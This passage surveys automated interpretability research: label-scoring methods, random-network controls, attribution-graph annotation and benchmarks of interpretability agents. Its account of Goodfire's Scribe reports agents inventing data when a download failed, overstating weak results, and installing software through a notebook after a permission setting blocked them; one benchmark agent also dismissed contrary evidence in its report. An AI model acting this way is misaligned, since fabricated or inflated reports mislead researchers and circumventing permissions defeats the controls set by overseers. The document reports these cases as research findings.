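GPT-4 may have been bad at finding the right description, or there may have been no short description to find. One of the original experiments points to the second explanation. The team started from a random direction in the activations of layer 10, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated the process. These directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, with the same kind of explainer. The comparison favours the directions because the team adjusted them to raise that same score. The result shows that the space contains directions that are easy to describe, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them.

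Sparse autoencoders find directions without using labels, so they offer a fairer test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the same scoring to the autoencoders' features and found that they scored higher than the alternatives. Scores were considerably lower on random excerpts alone, but the features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

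With millions of features, simulating an activation for every token costs too much. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline with five cheaper ways to score a label. Two have become common, and *Group-SAE* (2024) describes them clearly. In detection, a model reads the label and says which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it has to pick out the particular tokens that do so. SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses a score of the same kind, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes as the share of correct answers:

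score = (1/M) × (number of texts for which the model's yes or no is correct)

where M is the number of texts. If half of them activate the feature, guessing earns 0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore worthless on this scale, though as a correlation it would have put a GPT-2 neuron far above the average.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labels for features of a small Llama model scored fairly well, with medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. When the scorer predicted that a feature was active, it was right 85 per cent of the time, but it found only 64 per cent of the cases where the feature was active, which suggests that many labels were too narrow.

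*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gets higher scores by changing the target model. It trains a transformer in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Labels for 100 of its neurons scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.565 for a minimal one. The explainer in all three cases was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024. Better units seem to have improved labelling more than more capable explainers have, which is a problem for the argument from skill but encouraging for the method.

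Even a score of 0.866 can overstate how well a label predicts when a neuron is active, because the test used ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Suppose a neuron is active in one text out of a hundred, and its label is right 87 per cent of the time for active and silent texts alike. Among 1,000 texts, the label would pick out about 9 of the 10 active ones and about 129 of the 990 silent ones. The label is informative, since a text it picks out is over six times as likely as average to activate the neuron, but most of the texts it picks out would not activate it.

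### What a high score leaves open

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether labels for GPT-2 neurons held beyond the excerpts used to score them. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words that fit each label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered it.

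The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the examples that fit their labels, and the labels fit only half of the examples on which the neurons were active. For instance, the "days of the week" neuron responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, labels with higher original scores were not more accurate.

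How can a label score so well and be so inaccurate? Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt with "2001" in it could expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

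1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

and the wrong label gets a perfect score 99.5 per cent of the time.

The original team claimed only that a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, whereas Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. A label could fail this stricter test by ignoring weak activations that hardly matter, but that would not explain the lack of activation on "Thursday".

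The obvious remedy is to test labels on text written to expose their errors. Bills and colleagues had already raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising its labels in light of the resulting activations. Another method, Summarize and Score, generates new texts from a label and measures how much more strongly they activate the component than unrelated text does. Atkinson and Feucht report that it recovered 88 per cent of the known answers in an artificial test, and about 67 per cent when the researchers added noise or restricted the texts available.

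Such a test would catch the label that wrongly includes "2001", but not one that is too narrow, because examples generated from a label never include what the label leaves out. Agents that choose their own experiments can look for both kinds of error.

A label can also describe what activates a neuron without saying what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It could be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both. Huang and colleagues tested what neurons do by swapping activations between prompts. If certain neurons represent years, giving them their values from "The year after 2000 is" while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001.

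Huang and colleagues tried this kind of swap with numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where the labels helped a little. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so groups of neurons did carry these concepts, but the labels failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron that could change the answer by itself, and they doubt that neurons are the right thing to label.

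This doesn't necessarily contradict the original finding that correlation is a good proxy for the ablation score, because the two tests measure different things. The ablation score measures whether the simulated activations are accurate enough to preserve GPT-2's predictions, not whether the neuron does the job its label suggests. A simulator could predict the full-stop neuron's activations perfectly and pass the ablation test without anyone learning what the neuron is for.

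More recent methods are meant to fill this gap. One score that Paulo and colleagues introduced rates a label by the effects of intervening on the feature, and it explains some features that the other scores miss. But *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a 2026 workshop paper, says that researchers still often use labels without such a check.

Finally, a label can be accurate without describing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled a sample of features and took the fuzzing test. In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those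 of the trained ones. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, which left the network no way to match repeated words.

How can a random network have features worth naming? One possibility is that they come from the text. Suppose an input x is a mixture Dz of a few active concepts z. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

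which is a mixture of the same concepts along new directions, and an autoencoder can find them again. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

If a feature of a random network responds to the word "river", then "river" is a correct label for it. The mistake would be to take a high average score as evidence of learned computation. To tell the two apart, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

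H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "river" has H = 0, while one that responds equally to "river", "stream", "creek" and "brook" has H = 2. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers. In the random ones it did not, and features stuck to one word or a few. A wide spread is no proof of abstraction, since the meaningless control had a wide spread too, but together with a good label score it is a useful sign.

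Some evidence does show a difference between trained and random networks. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that label scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer difference in their smallest model, but it narrowed as the models grew. In another study, networks trained on chess yielded much better features than random ones. Heap and colleagues used only Pythia models and one collection of text, and they do not claim that the features of trained models are uninteresting. They ask researchers to report scores for a random network alongside those for the trained one, which would take little extra work.

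This problem is especially serious for abstract reasoning. A feature for "the third item repeats the first" would respond to texts that have no words in common, so a labeller would have to notice how the words within each text relate to each other. An average dominated by single-word features is very weak evidence of whether a labeller can do this.

The scores' weaknesses also matter more when researchers use the scores to train explainers. In 2024, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the best-scoring of many candidate labels. Labelling with the resulting explainer takes little compute, but the training doesn't reward it for capturing anything the score doesn't measure.

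### Naming the steps of a computation

Accurate labels for every feature would not explain how a model reaches an answer. Attribution graphs explain more of this, because they show which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. But the steps become visible only after someone sorts the features into larger groups, called supernodes, and this sorting can take one or two hours per graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to sort the features in graphs of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model.

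The explainer first describes each feature, using five texts that activate it and the tokens that it makes more or less likely. If a feature mainly promotes a certain output, the description begins with "say", which distinguishes "say Texas" from "Texas". The descriptions therefore partly cover what a feature does, as well as what triggers it. GPT-5 mini then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with nearly 600 costs about 60 cents.

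The main test used 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, such as "The capital of the state containing Los Angeles is". Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, call a middle step like California the bridge entity. It appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so an explainer that finds it has found a reasoning step the model never wrote down. Patel and colleagues report that their method produced a group for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 cases. In two of the other cases, the graph contained features for the bridge entity but the explainer overlooked them, and in the last the graph contained no such features.

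GPT-5 mini can identify Los Angeles as a city in California without the feature descriptions, and it was also given the prompt and the target model's three most likely answers. It could therefore have worked out "California" first and then looked for features to match. Its instructions were to name groups based only on the descriptions of their members, but such instructions do little to prevent this.

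The experiments provide better evidence. Suppressing the features in these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely, including on prompts that Gemma had originally got wrong. The explainer also didn't always supply the missing state. When Patel and colleagues ran the same procedure on Gemma's raw neurons, a prompt about Burlington produced no group for Vermont, although the same prompt had produced one with the transcoder features. Hiding the prompt from the explainer would be a more direct control.

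The groups also compared well with human annotations of 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It was right 67 per cent of the time for human groups, 81 to 83 per cent for automatic groups of similar size, and 22 per cent for random groups. But this test favours the automatic groups, because the explainer formed them from the same kind of descriptions, whereas people also consider where a feature sits in the graph and what it connects to. When the judging model had to match groups to the texts that activated their features, it scored about 82 per cent for both human and automatic groups.

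Having a model annotate graphs lets researchers examine ones that nobody would have spent hours on. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, had another model, GPT-5.4, rate them, and read the ten most promising themselves, two of which seemed interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many features related to rivers were active although the sentence never mentions water. When allowed to continue, Gemma wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which Patel and colleagues take as a sign of planning. But Gemma may just associate "North Fork" with rivers. They present the search as a way to generate hypotheses, and testing this one would require an experiment.

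Addition was much harder for the explainer. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths, where one works out the last digit exactly and the other estimates the size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 sums to see whether it would find a similar structure. For 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, it produced groups such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits". Only 12 of the 1,885 groups across all the sums had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism.

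Gemma may add slightly differently from Haiku, but the label scores did not indicate that anything was missing. On a sample of 20 sums, the judging model picked the right feature 87 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works. A group labelled "digit tokens", for example, is coherent but explains nothing about addition.

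The middle step in the questions about capitals is a named thing that many texts mention, but carrying a digit and matching the third item of a pattern to the first are operations. The texts that activate a feature may not show its role in such an operation, and the explainer also lacked information about each feature's layer, position and links to other features.

Other methods use some of this missing evidence. *ADAG* (2026) describes each group by both the inputs that influence it and the outputs it contributes to. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* runs the target model on new prompts about particular concepts and groups the features that respond in similar ways.

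## Can a model plan and run the experiments?

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses experiments on a target model, runs them and interprets the results. It can write its own texts, whereas most labelling methods give the explainer a fixed set.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to run experiments. The model writes a command, such as a line of Python that feeds a sentence to the target model and returns a neuron's activation. The software executes the command and adds the result to the model's context. The model can then keep, revise or drop its hypothesis and write the next test. Its tools limit what it can learn. For example, to find out what a feature does, and not just what triggers it, the model needs a tool that changes activations.

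### Functions with known answers

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of such agents in *FIND*. They built more than 2,000 functions whose workings they knew, mostly without using trained networks, and asked language models to describe them. Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for a similar collection of networks that year.

Half of the functions take numbers and compute things like |x| or ax + b, sometimes with added noise or random values on part of the range. Another thousand transform strings, for instance by reversing a word or turning "abc" into "abd", and most of these combine two operations.

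The remaining functions imitate parts of a language model. Some behave like a neuron and return a high value for words related to a concept such as road transport. Others apply a rule with an exception, such as mapping countries to their capitals but returning "undefined" for countries in Asia. Vicuna-13B, an older open model, produces the outputs of these functions by following instructions that the agent cannot see.

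The agent sees only inputs and outputs. At its best, GPT-4 chose its inputs sensibly. For example, it tried vehicles that travel by land, sea and air to find out which kind of transport a function responded to. But the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately.

GPT-4's success depended heavily on the test. Its code reproduced 23 per cent of the string functions, but its verbal descriptions of such functions scored 82 per cent. Another model scored each description by using it to pick the matching input and output from three candidates, two of which came from other functions. An incomplete description can pass this test. Suppose a function changes the last letter of a word and then reverses the word, so that "apple" becomes "flppa". The description "reverses the word" wrongly predicts "elppa", but it passes because "flppa" is still a better match than "BPPLE".

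The agents also searched too narrowly. They tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds only to spiders or to *The New York Times*. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten words to start from, two of them relevant, its score on the concept functions rose from 56 to 89 per cent. But GPT-4 also scored 89 per cent when it saw the outputs for those ten words and ran no experiments, so it had lacked a good example, and further experiments added nothing. Experiments did help with functions like the one for capitals, where GPT-4 scored 74 per cent from the list alone, 78 per cent from its own experiments and 92 per cent with both.

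Small exceptions were another weakness, and it is easy to see why. Suppose a numeric function is broken on a stretch 10 units wide, and the agent tries 10 random points between −128 and 128. The chance that it misses the stretch completely is

(1 − 10/256)¹⁰ ≈ 0.67

Unless something makes the agent suspect an exception, it will usually describe the function as if there were none.

GPT-4 is more than three years old, so these success rates are no guide to current agents. The oddest failure, that Llama-2 often made up a function's output without running it, is no guide either. Narrow search and missed exceptions are harder to dismiss as outdated, because they arise when an agent can run only a few of very many possible tests.

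### Refining a label by experiment

InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando presented in May 2026, applies the loop to real networks, mainly Google's Gemma-2 models. A supervising model passes each request to one of two subagents. One explains a given feature, and the other finds features to explain.

The explaining agent starts from an ordinary label. For each hypothesis it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the target. Seven measures then score the hypothesis. Some resemble the detection and fuzzing tests for labels, while others compare the activations directly. One of these is the effect size

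d = (mean activation on the 12 prompts − mean activation on the 12 controls) / pooled standard deviation

The agent orders the hypotheses by their average rank on the seven measures, looks at where they did worst, and writes new ones. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both, because the feature may respond to unrelated things.

One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the texts were in informal French, which the label didn't mention. All four of the agent's revised labels mentioned French.

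Those four revisions also show how noisy the tests are. One described informal French phrases in discussions of technology, troubleshooting and online communication, and had an effect size of 2.53. Another described nearly the same thing and had an effect size of −0.72, which means that the prompts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. The scores probably differ because the agent writes new prompts for each hypothesis. With only 12 of each kind, a score depends on the prompts as well as the label.

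For their main result, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often at least one of the agent's revisions, up to four per feature, ranked above the original label. This happened for 79 per cent of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent of 60 with Claude Sonnet 4. They conclude that refinement consistently beats a single attempt. But if the original and four revisions were equally good and ranked at random, at least one revision would still rank above the original 80 per cent of the time.

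With Claude, the final revision ranked first for 14 features and the original label for 10. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first 37 per cent of the time, well above the 20 per cent expected by chance. The French example shows that the loop can correct a bad label, but these results are not evidence that it usually improves labels. Comparing only the original and final labels, on prompts that neither label had influenced, would be much more informative.

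The loop is fast and cheap enough for such a comparison. In a test with GPT-4o mini, it took 13 model calls, about three minutes and $0.006 per feature, compared with one call, seven seconds and $0.0002 for a simple label.

InterpAgent's other half, the search for features, relies more on statistics than on planning. It takes groups of prompts, such as sentences in different languages, and records how active every feature is on each prompt. Standard tests then pick out the features that are more active in one group than in the others. This produces far too many candidates, so a language model screens them. For the Romance languages, the model kept 18 of 2,453 candidates.

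Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried the search on the neurons of a small transformer trained on Python code. Other researchers had already studied by hand how this network closes quotation marks and identified four important neurons. The search found two of them in under two minutes, whereas the manual analysis had taken about a day. The search had help, though, because the prompts were already sorted into categories that included single-quoted and double-quoted strings. Someone who didn't know that this distinction mattered would not have sorted them that way.

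Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that language models are worse at writing informative tests for features that are abstract or depend on context. This is the most important limitation for studying abstract reasoning. Writing a prompt in French is easy, but it takes more thought to write a prompt that contains an abstract relation and a control that uses the same words without the relation.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

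*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares agents directly with human experts. In each of 20 tasks, ten agents each received a concept, such as cats, Portuguese or tax filing, and had to find the feature that best represents it in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model from 2024. Each search covered the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for one of the model's layers.

The agents had a single tool, which took up to 64 texts at a time and reported either which features were most active or how active particular features were. They could use it as many times as they liked before submitting one feature. The researchers then used texts the agents had not seen to compare that feature with a reference feature that experts had chosen.

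They scored each feature in three ways. Prominence depends on how highly the feature ranks among all 131,072 on texts about the concept. If r is the agent's average rank and r_exp the expert's,

prominence = 100 × 2r_exp / (r + r_exp)

Selectivity measures whether the feature is more active on those texts than on controls, which include deliberately confusing ones such as English sentences about Portuguese. The researchers consider every pair of one text and one control, and calculate

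selectivity = 100 × (2 × share of pairs in the right order − 1)

with a minimum of zero. The Portuguese task had eight texts and twelve controls and therefore 96 pairs. A feature that orders 68 of them correctly scores 42.

For the steering score, the researchers add the feature's direction to the residual stream, and GPT-4o judges how much more the model's output relates to the concept. The increase must be larger than the one produced by a random direction of the same size.

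| Chosen by | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra was not among the agents.

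The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond selectively to a concept, but their features were much worse at steering. Tan and colleagues describe this as a lag in causal validation, but the agents could not validate anything causally because their tool only reported activations. Some of the expert features came from a public list of features already known to steer well. The steering scores therefore show that a selective feature often has little effect on the output, but not how well the agents would have done if they had been able to try steering.

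Averaging also lowers the scores of some good answers. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's, at 88.8 against 85. But the feature was weakly active, so its average rank was about 49 times the expert's. Its prominence score of 4 lowered its average score to 64.

The records of individual searches are more informative than the averages. While searching for a feature that represents cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. It then wrote sentences in which "cat" is only part of a word. "Copycat killer" produced an activation of 44 and "catalytic converter" one of 25, so the feature was detecting the letters. Opus 5 rejected it and chose another, the same one the experts chose.

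The same model failed badly on Portuguese, even though it had designed a good experiment. It wrote a sentence in Portuguese and translated it into Spanish and English. It eventually submitted a feature that its own control had ruled out, with an activation of 3.8 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on the English one. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature that responds to descriptions of clinical symptoms. Its feature was highly active on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, which the model dismissed as negligible in its report.

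According to the argument from skill, interpreting a network takes the same abilities as other reasoning. This benchmark offers some support, since the agents' scores correlate at 0.80 with an index of general capability. Running more experiments was not similarly linked to higher scores. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 texts per task and came seventh, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first. Tan and colleagues conclude that good counterexamples and a correct reading of the results matter more than how much an agent searches.

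However, these tasks leave out the hardest part of the work. They specified which concept to look for, in which layer, and that one feature should represent it. The concepts were also mostly languages, topics and types of document, which are much easier to write test sentences for than the steps of an inference. And every agent was far more capable than its target model.

### Open-ended experiments

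Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, gives its agents much more freedom. *You and Your Research Agent* describes the company's several months of experience with Scribe, an agent its staff use for experiments. This is the company's own account, and it offers examples and impressions rather than success rates. It dates from the time of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so newer models may behave better.

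Scribe works in a computational notebook, a document that combines code, results and comments. The notebook keeps everything in memory between steps, so an agent can load a large model once and run many short experiments on it. If an experiment fails, the agent can correct a few lines without starting again. A researcher can later read the notebook to see what the agent did.

In one early trial, Goodfire gave Scribe a genomics model called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder for it and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to find interesting features. The features Scribe picked out included one for ribosomal RNA that Goodfire's researchers and their partners had already reported in their paper on Evo 2. Goodfire does not say how it ruled out the possibility that the language model behind Scribe had seen this result in its training data. In another experiment, Scribe looked for the neurons that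 let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi.

Experiments have no equivalent of the tests that show whether software works, and the agents in this account tended to be too optimistic. When an agent couldn't download a dataset, for instance, it might invent data that showed the expected trend. Agents also presented poor results as a "meaningful signal", or stressed the one input in a hundred that had worked. They might report a breakthrough when a bug had produced an accuracy of 100 per cent.

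A second model can catch some of these errors. In one case, GPT-5 read the record of an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4 and found a mistake in the code. Goodfire also lets several agents work on the same question and treats agreement between them as a form of replication. This is weaker than replication by independent teams, because copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots.

People still have to check the results, which Goodfire calls the main bottleneck. One premise of the argument from skill is that checking an explanation takes much less work than finding one. That may well be true of a single experiment, but when agents run dozens in parallel, checking them all can still take more time than people have.

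The company also saw agents try to install software, get blocked by a permission setting, and then realise they could install it through the notebook instead. Researchers who give an agent a general tool for running code therefore need to restrict that tool separately.

### How an agent might study the ABA pattern

None of these examples involves abstract reasoning. In the ABA task, the evidence could not show whether the heads in the intermediate layers record "an A comes next" or "the rule here is ABA". As a hypothetical example, an agent might try to tell these possibilities apart by testing longer patterns.

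The model running the experiments would first check that the target model can continue the pattern ABBA with random tokens. It would then take a prompt whose complete examples follow ABBA and whose last example stops at "ks, ixe", so the right answer is "ixe", the B. It would replace the output of the attention heads at the end of this prompt with their output from a donor prompt that uses other tokens.

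The first donor also follows ABBA but stops one item later, at "dov, urm, urm", where an A comes next. The second follows ABAA and stops at "dov, urm", where an A comes next too. Each hypothesis predicts a different pair of answers:

| What the heads carry | Answer with the first donor | Answer with the second donor |
|---|---|---|
| The next variable | ks | ks |
| The rule | ixe | ks |
| The place in the pattern | ks | ixe |
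| The token itself | dov | dov |

Heads that carried both the rule and the place would give the same answers as heads that carried the next variable, so the agent would need another experiment to tell the two cases apart. It might also get an answer that isn't in the table and have to think of a new hypothesis.

An agent could easily repeat other agents' mistakes here. If a bug prevented the replacement, the model would answer "ixe" both times, and an agent that ran only the first test would take this as evidence that the heads carry the rule. To guard against this, the agent could run a swap with a known effect, such as replacing the whole residual stream at the end of the prompt in the last layer, which should make the model answer "dov". An agent that designs good controls and then ignores them, as Opus 5 did with Portuguese, would still get the wrong answer.

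### Reading the weights directly

All these agents learn about a network by running it. By contrast, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, found that frontier models, and GPT-6 Astra in particular, can interpret and modify a network's raw weights given as text. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, drew attention to the new paper on 3 November 2026. He reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba, could do the same with one of the paper's examples while running on his laptop.

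A very small network shows how this is possible in principle. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, and computes

y = max(0, 1·x) + max(0, −1·x)

Anyone who knows the formula can work out from the weights that the output is |x|, without testing any inputs. This would be valuable because an agent that tests a function at ten points can easily miss an exception, whereas the weights determine the output for every input.

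Larger networks are much harder to read, partly because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their weights changes the list of numbers but not what the network does. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* describes this as an obstacle for every project that trains models to interpret weights. A layer with only ten hidden units can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders.

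Size is an even more basic obstacle. Written out as text, the nine billion weights of Gemma-2-9B would fill a language model's context many times over. A large network would have to be broken into smaller parts before a language model could read it. Goodfire reports using its method to split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simpler pieces, but an algorithm does the splitting, and no language model reads the weights.

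## Do agents find what human researchers found, and what would that prove?

The obvious way to test a research agent is to give it a problem that people have already solved and see whether it reaches the same answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They had an agent explain the components of six circuits that other researchers had explained in published papers, then compared the two sets of explanations. The agent did fairly well, but most of the paper explains why such a result proves less than it seems to.

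### Six circuits with published answers

The best known of the six circuits performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small answers "Mary". In the published account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to reduce attention to "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

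| Task | What the model has to do | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | End a war that began in 1732 in a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Add the "O" to "Chief Executive Officer -> CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
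| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one object among several | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Say what a particular box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of components, so it did not have to find the circuits itself. It studied each component separately with four tools. One was the logit lens, which turns a component's output directly into scores for the next token, without the averaged matrix that the Jacobian lens uses. The other three run activation patching, show where a head attends, and number the tokens in a prompt so the agent can find the right position.

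The agent averaged 4.5 rounds of experiments and 14.2 tool calls per component, and made 6,382 calls in all. Claude then grouped the components by function, using only the descriptions and evidence it already had.

In one run the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover in the published account. The head attended strongly to the person who wasn't giving anything, so the agent wrote new prompts to find out what this depended on. One was "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", and others replaced people with companies. The agent concluded that the head promotes the name of whoever hasn't acted yet, but only for people.

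This description reasonably matches "name mover", but it attributes the choice of the right name to one head. In the published account, earlier heads influence which name the name movers copy. An agent that studies each component alone can easily miss this dependence. The agent also said that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments had tested that claim.

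Three scores measured how well the agent's explanations agreed with the published ones. For the component score, GPT-5 read the agent's description of each component and picked the published description that fitted best. The score is the share of components that ended up in the right group. GPT-5 did the same with the agent's descriptions of whole groups. The third score depends only on which components the agent grouped together, not on how it described them. An algorithm pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible agree, and the score is the share that do.

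Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a much simpler one-shot system. In that system, Claude had to explain each component from a fixed set of results, including some from patching experiments with randomly chosen prompts, without running anything itself. Both systems scored fairly high and did about equally well, but neither consistently matched the published explanations.

One possible reason the extra experiments added so little is that the standard results were already enough for these circuits. Another is that the scores are too coarse to show an improvement, and the makeup of the published groups suggests that this is true in places. In the greater-than circuit, one group contains all the MLPs and the other all the heads, so sorting the components by type gives the correct groups. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 entries belong to one group, the "value fetchers". An explainer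 that gave every head this label would get a component score of 62.5 per cent.

### When the published answer is doubtful

An agent that disagrees with a published answer is not always wrong. Another paper had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text. They found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

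The label has some basis, since a head that picks the previous token this often clearly favours it, and the head may behave more regularly on IOI sentences. But an agent could lose marks for accurately reporting what the head does the rest of the time.

The value fetchers are a more serious case. These heads are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. The rate was 90 per cent for one head and 2 per cent for another. For a third head, the top logit-lens token was an object from the wrong box in 66 per cent of cases. An example prompt has seven boxes, so a head that picks the right object 30 per cent of the time does better than chance and may still be contributing something. The label "value fetcher" could describe the 40 heads as a group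 better than it describes most of them individually.

Comparing only the final explanations also ignores how a system reached them. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test its ideas on new prompts a key advantage over the one-shot version, but none of the scores measures it. If the name mover really is inactive for companies, the agent has learned something useful, but the judge would match its explanation to "name mover" with or without that discovery.

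Crediting agents for a good research process would not fully solve this, because an agent can design a good experiment and still misread the results, as Claude Opus 5 did with Portuguese. If the extra experiments are worthwhile, the resulting explanation should be right about more new cases.

### What the agent knew beforehand

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. It listed the groups and the heads in each, identified by layer and number. It placed at least 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

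This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task. It also mostly avoided the published terms, although the one-shot version once described a head as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Both systems made mistakes about the circuit, even though Claude could recite it. So a few errors and some original wording are not evidence that a model worked out its answer from the experiments.

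Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it guessed that early heads link each object to its box, later heads look up the box in the question, and the last heads copy the object. This is broadly what the published paper found. Anyone who knows a few other circuits could make a similar guess, because there aren't many plausible ways for attention heads to do the task. Guessing is harder to rule out than memory, because asking the model whether it knows the paper won't reveal whether it could guess the answer.

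Either would help explain why the agent did no better than the one-shot system. If both systems start with most of the answer, further experiments add little. The comparison therefore can't show whether experiments would help an agent with a circuit that nobody has explained, which is the case that matters for saving labour.

### Mixing in false results

To find out whether Claude relied on the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They mixed each experimental result on the IOI task with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

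result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Shuffling attention, for example, moves the weights to the wrong tokens. At α = 0 the systems received the real results, and at α = 1 they received only shuffled ones. Both systems did nearly as well as with the real results up to about α = 0.7, but above that their scores fell sharply.

If Claude had ignored the experiments and recited the paper, the noise would have made little difference even at α = 1. The sharp drop is therefore good evidence that the systems used the results. Memory may still have played a part, because a model may use what it remembers when the evidence seems to confirm it and abandon it when the evidence is nonsense. The agent was also instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results.

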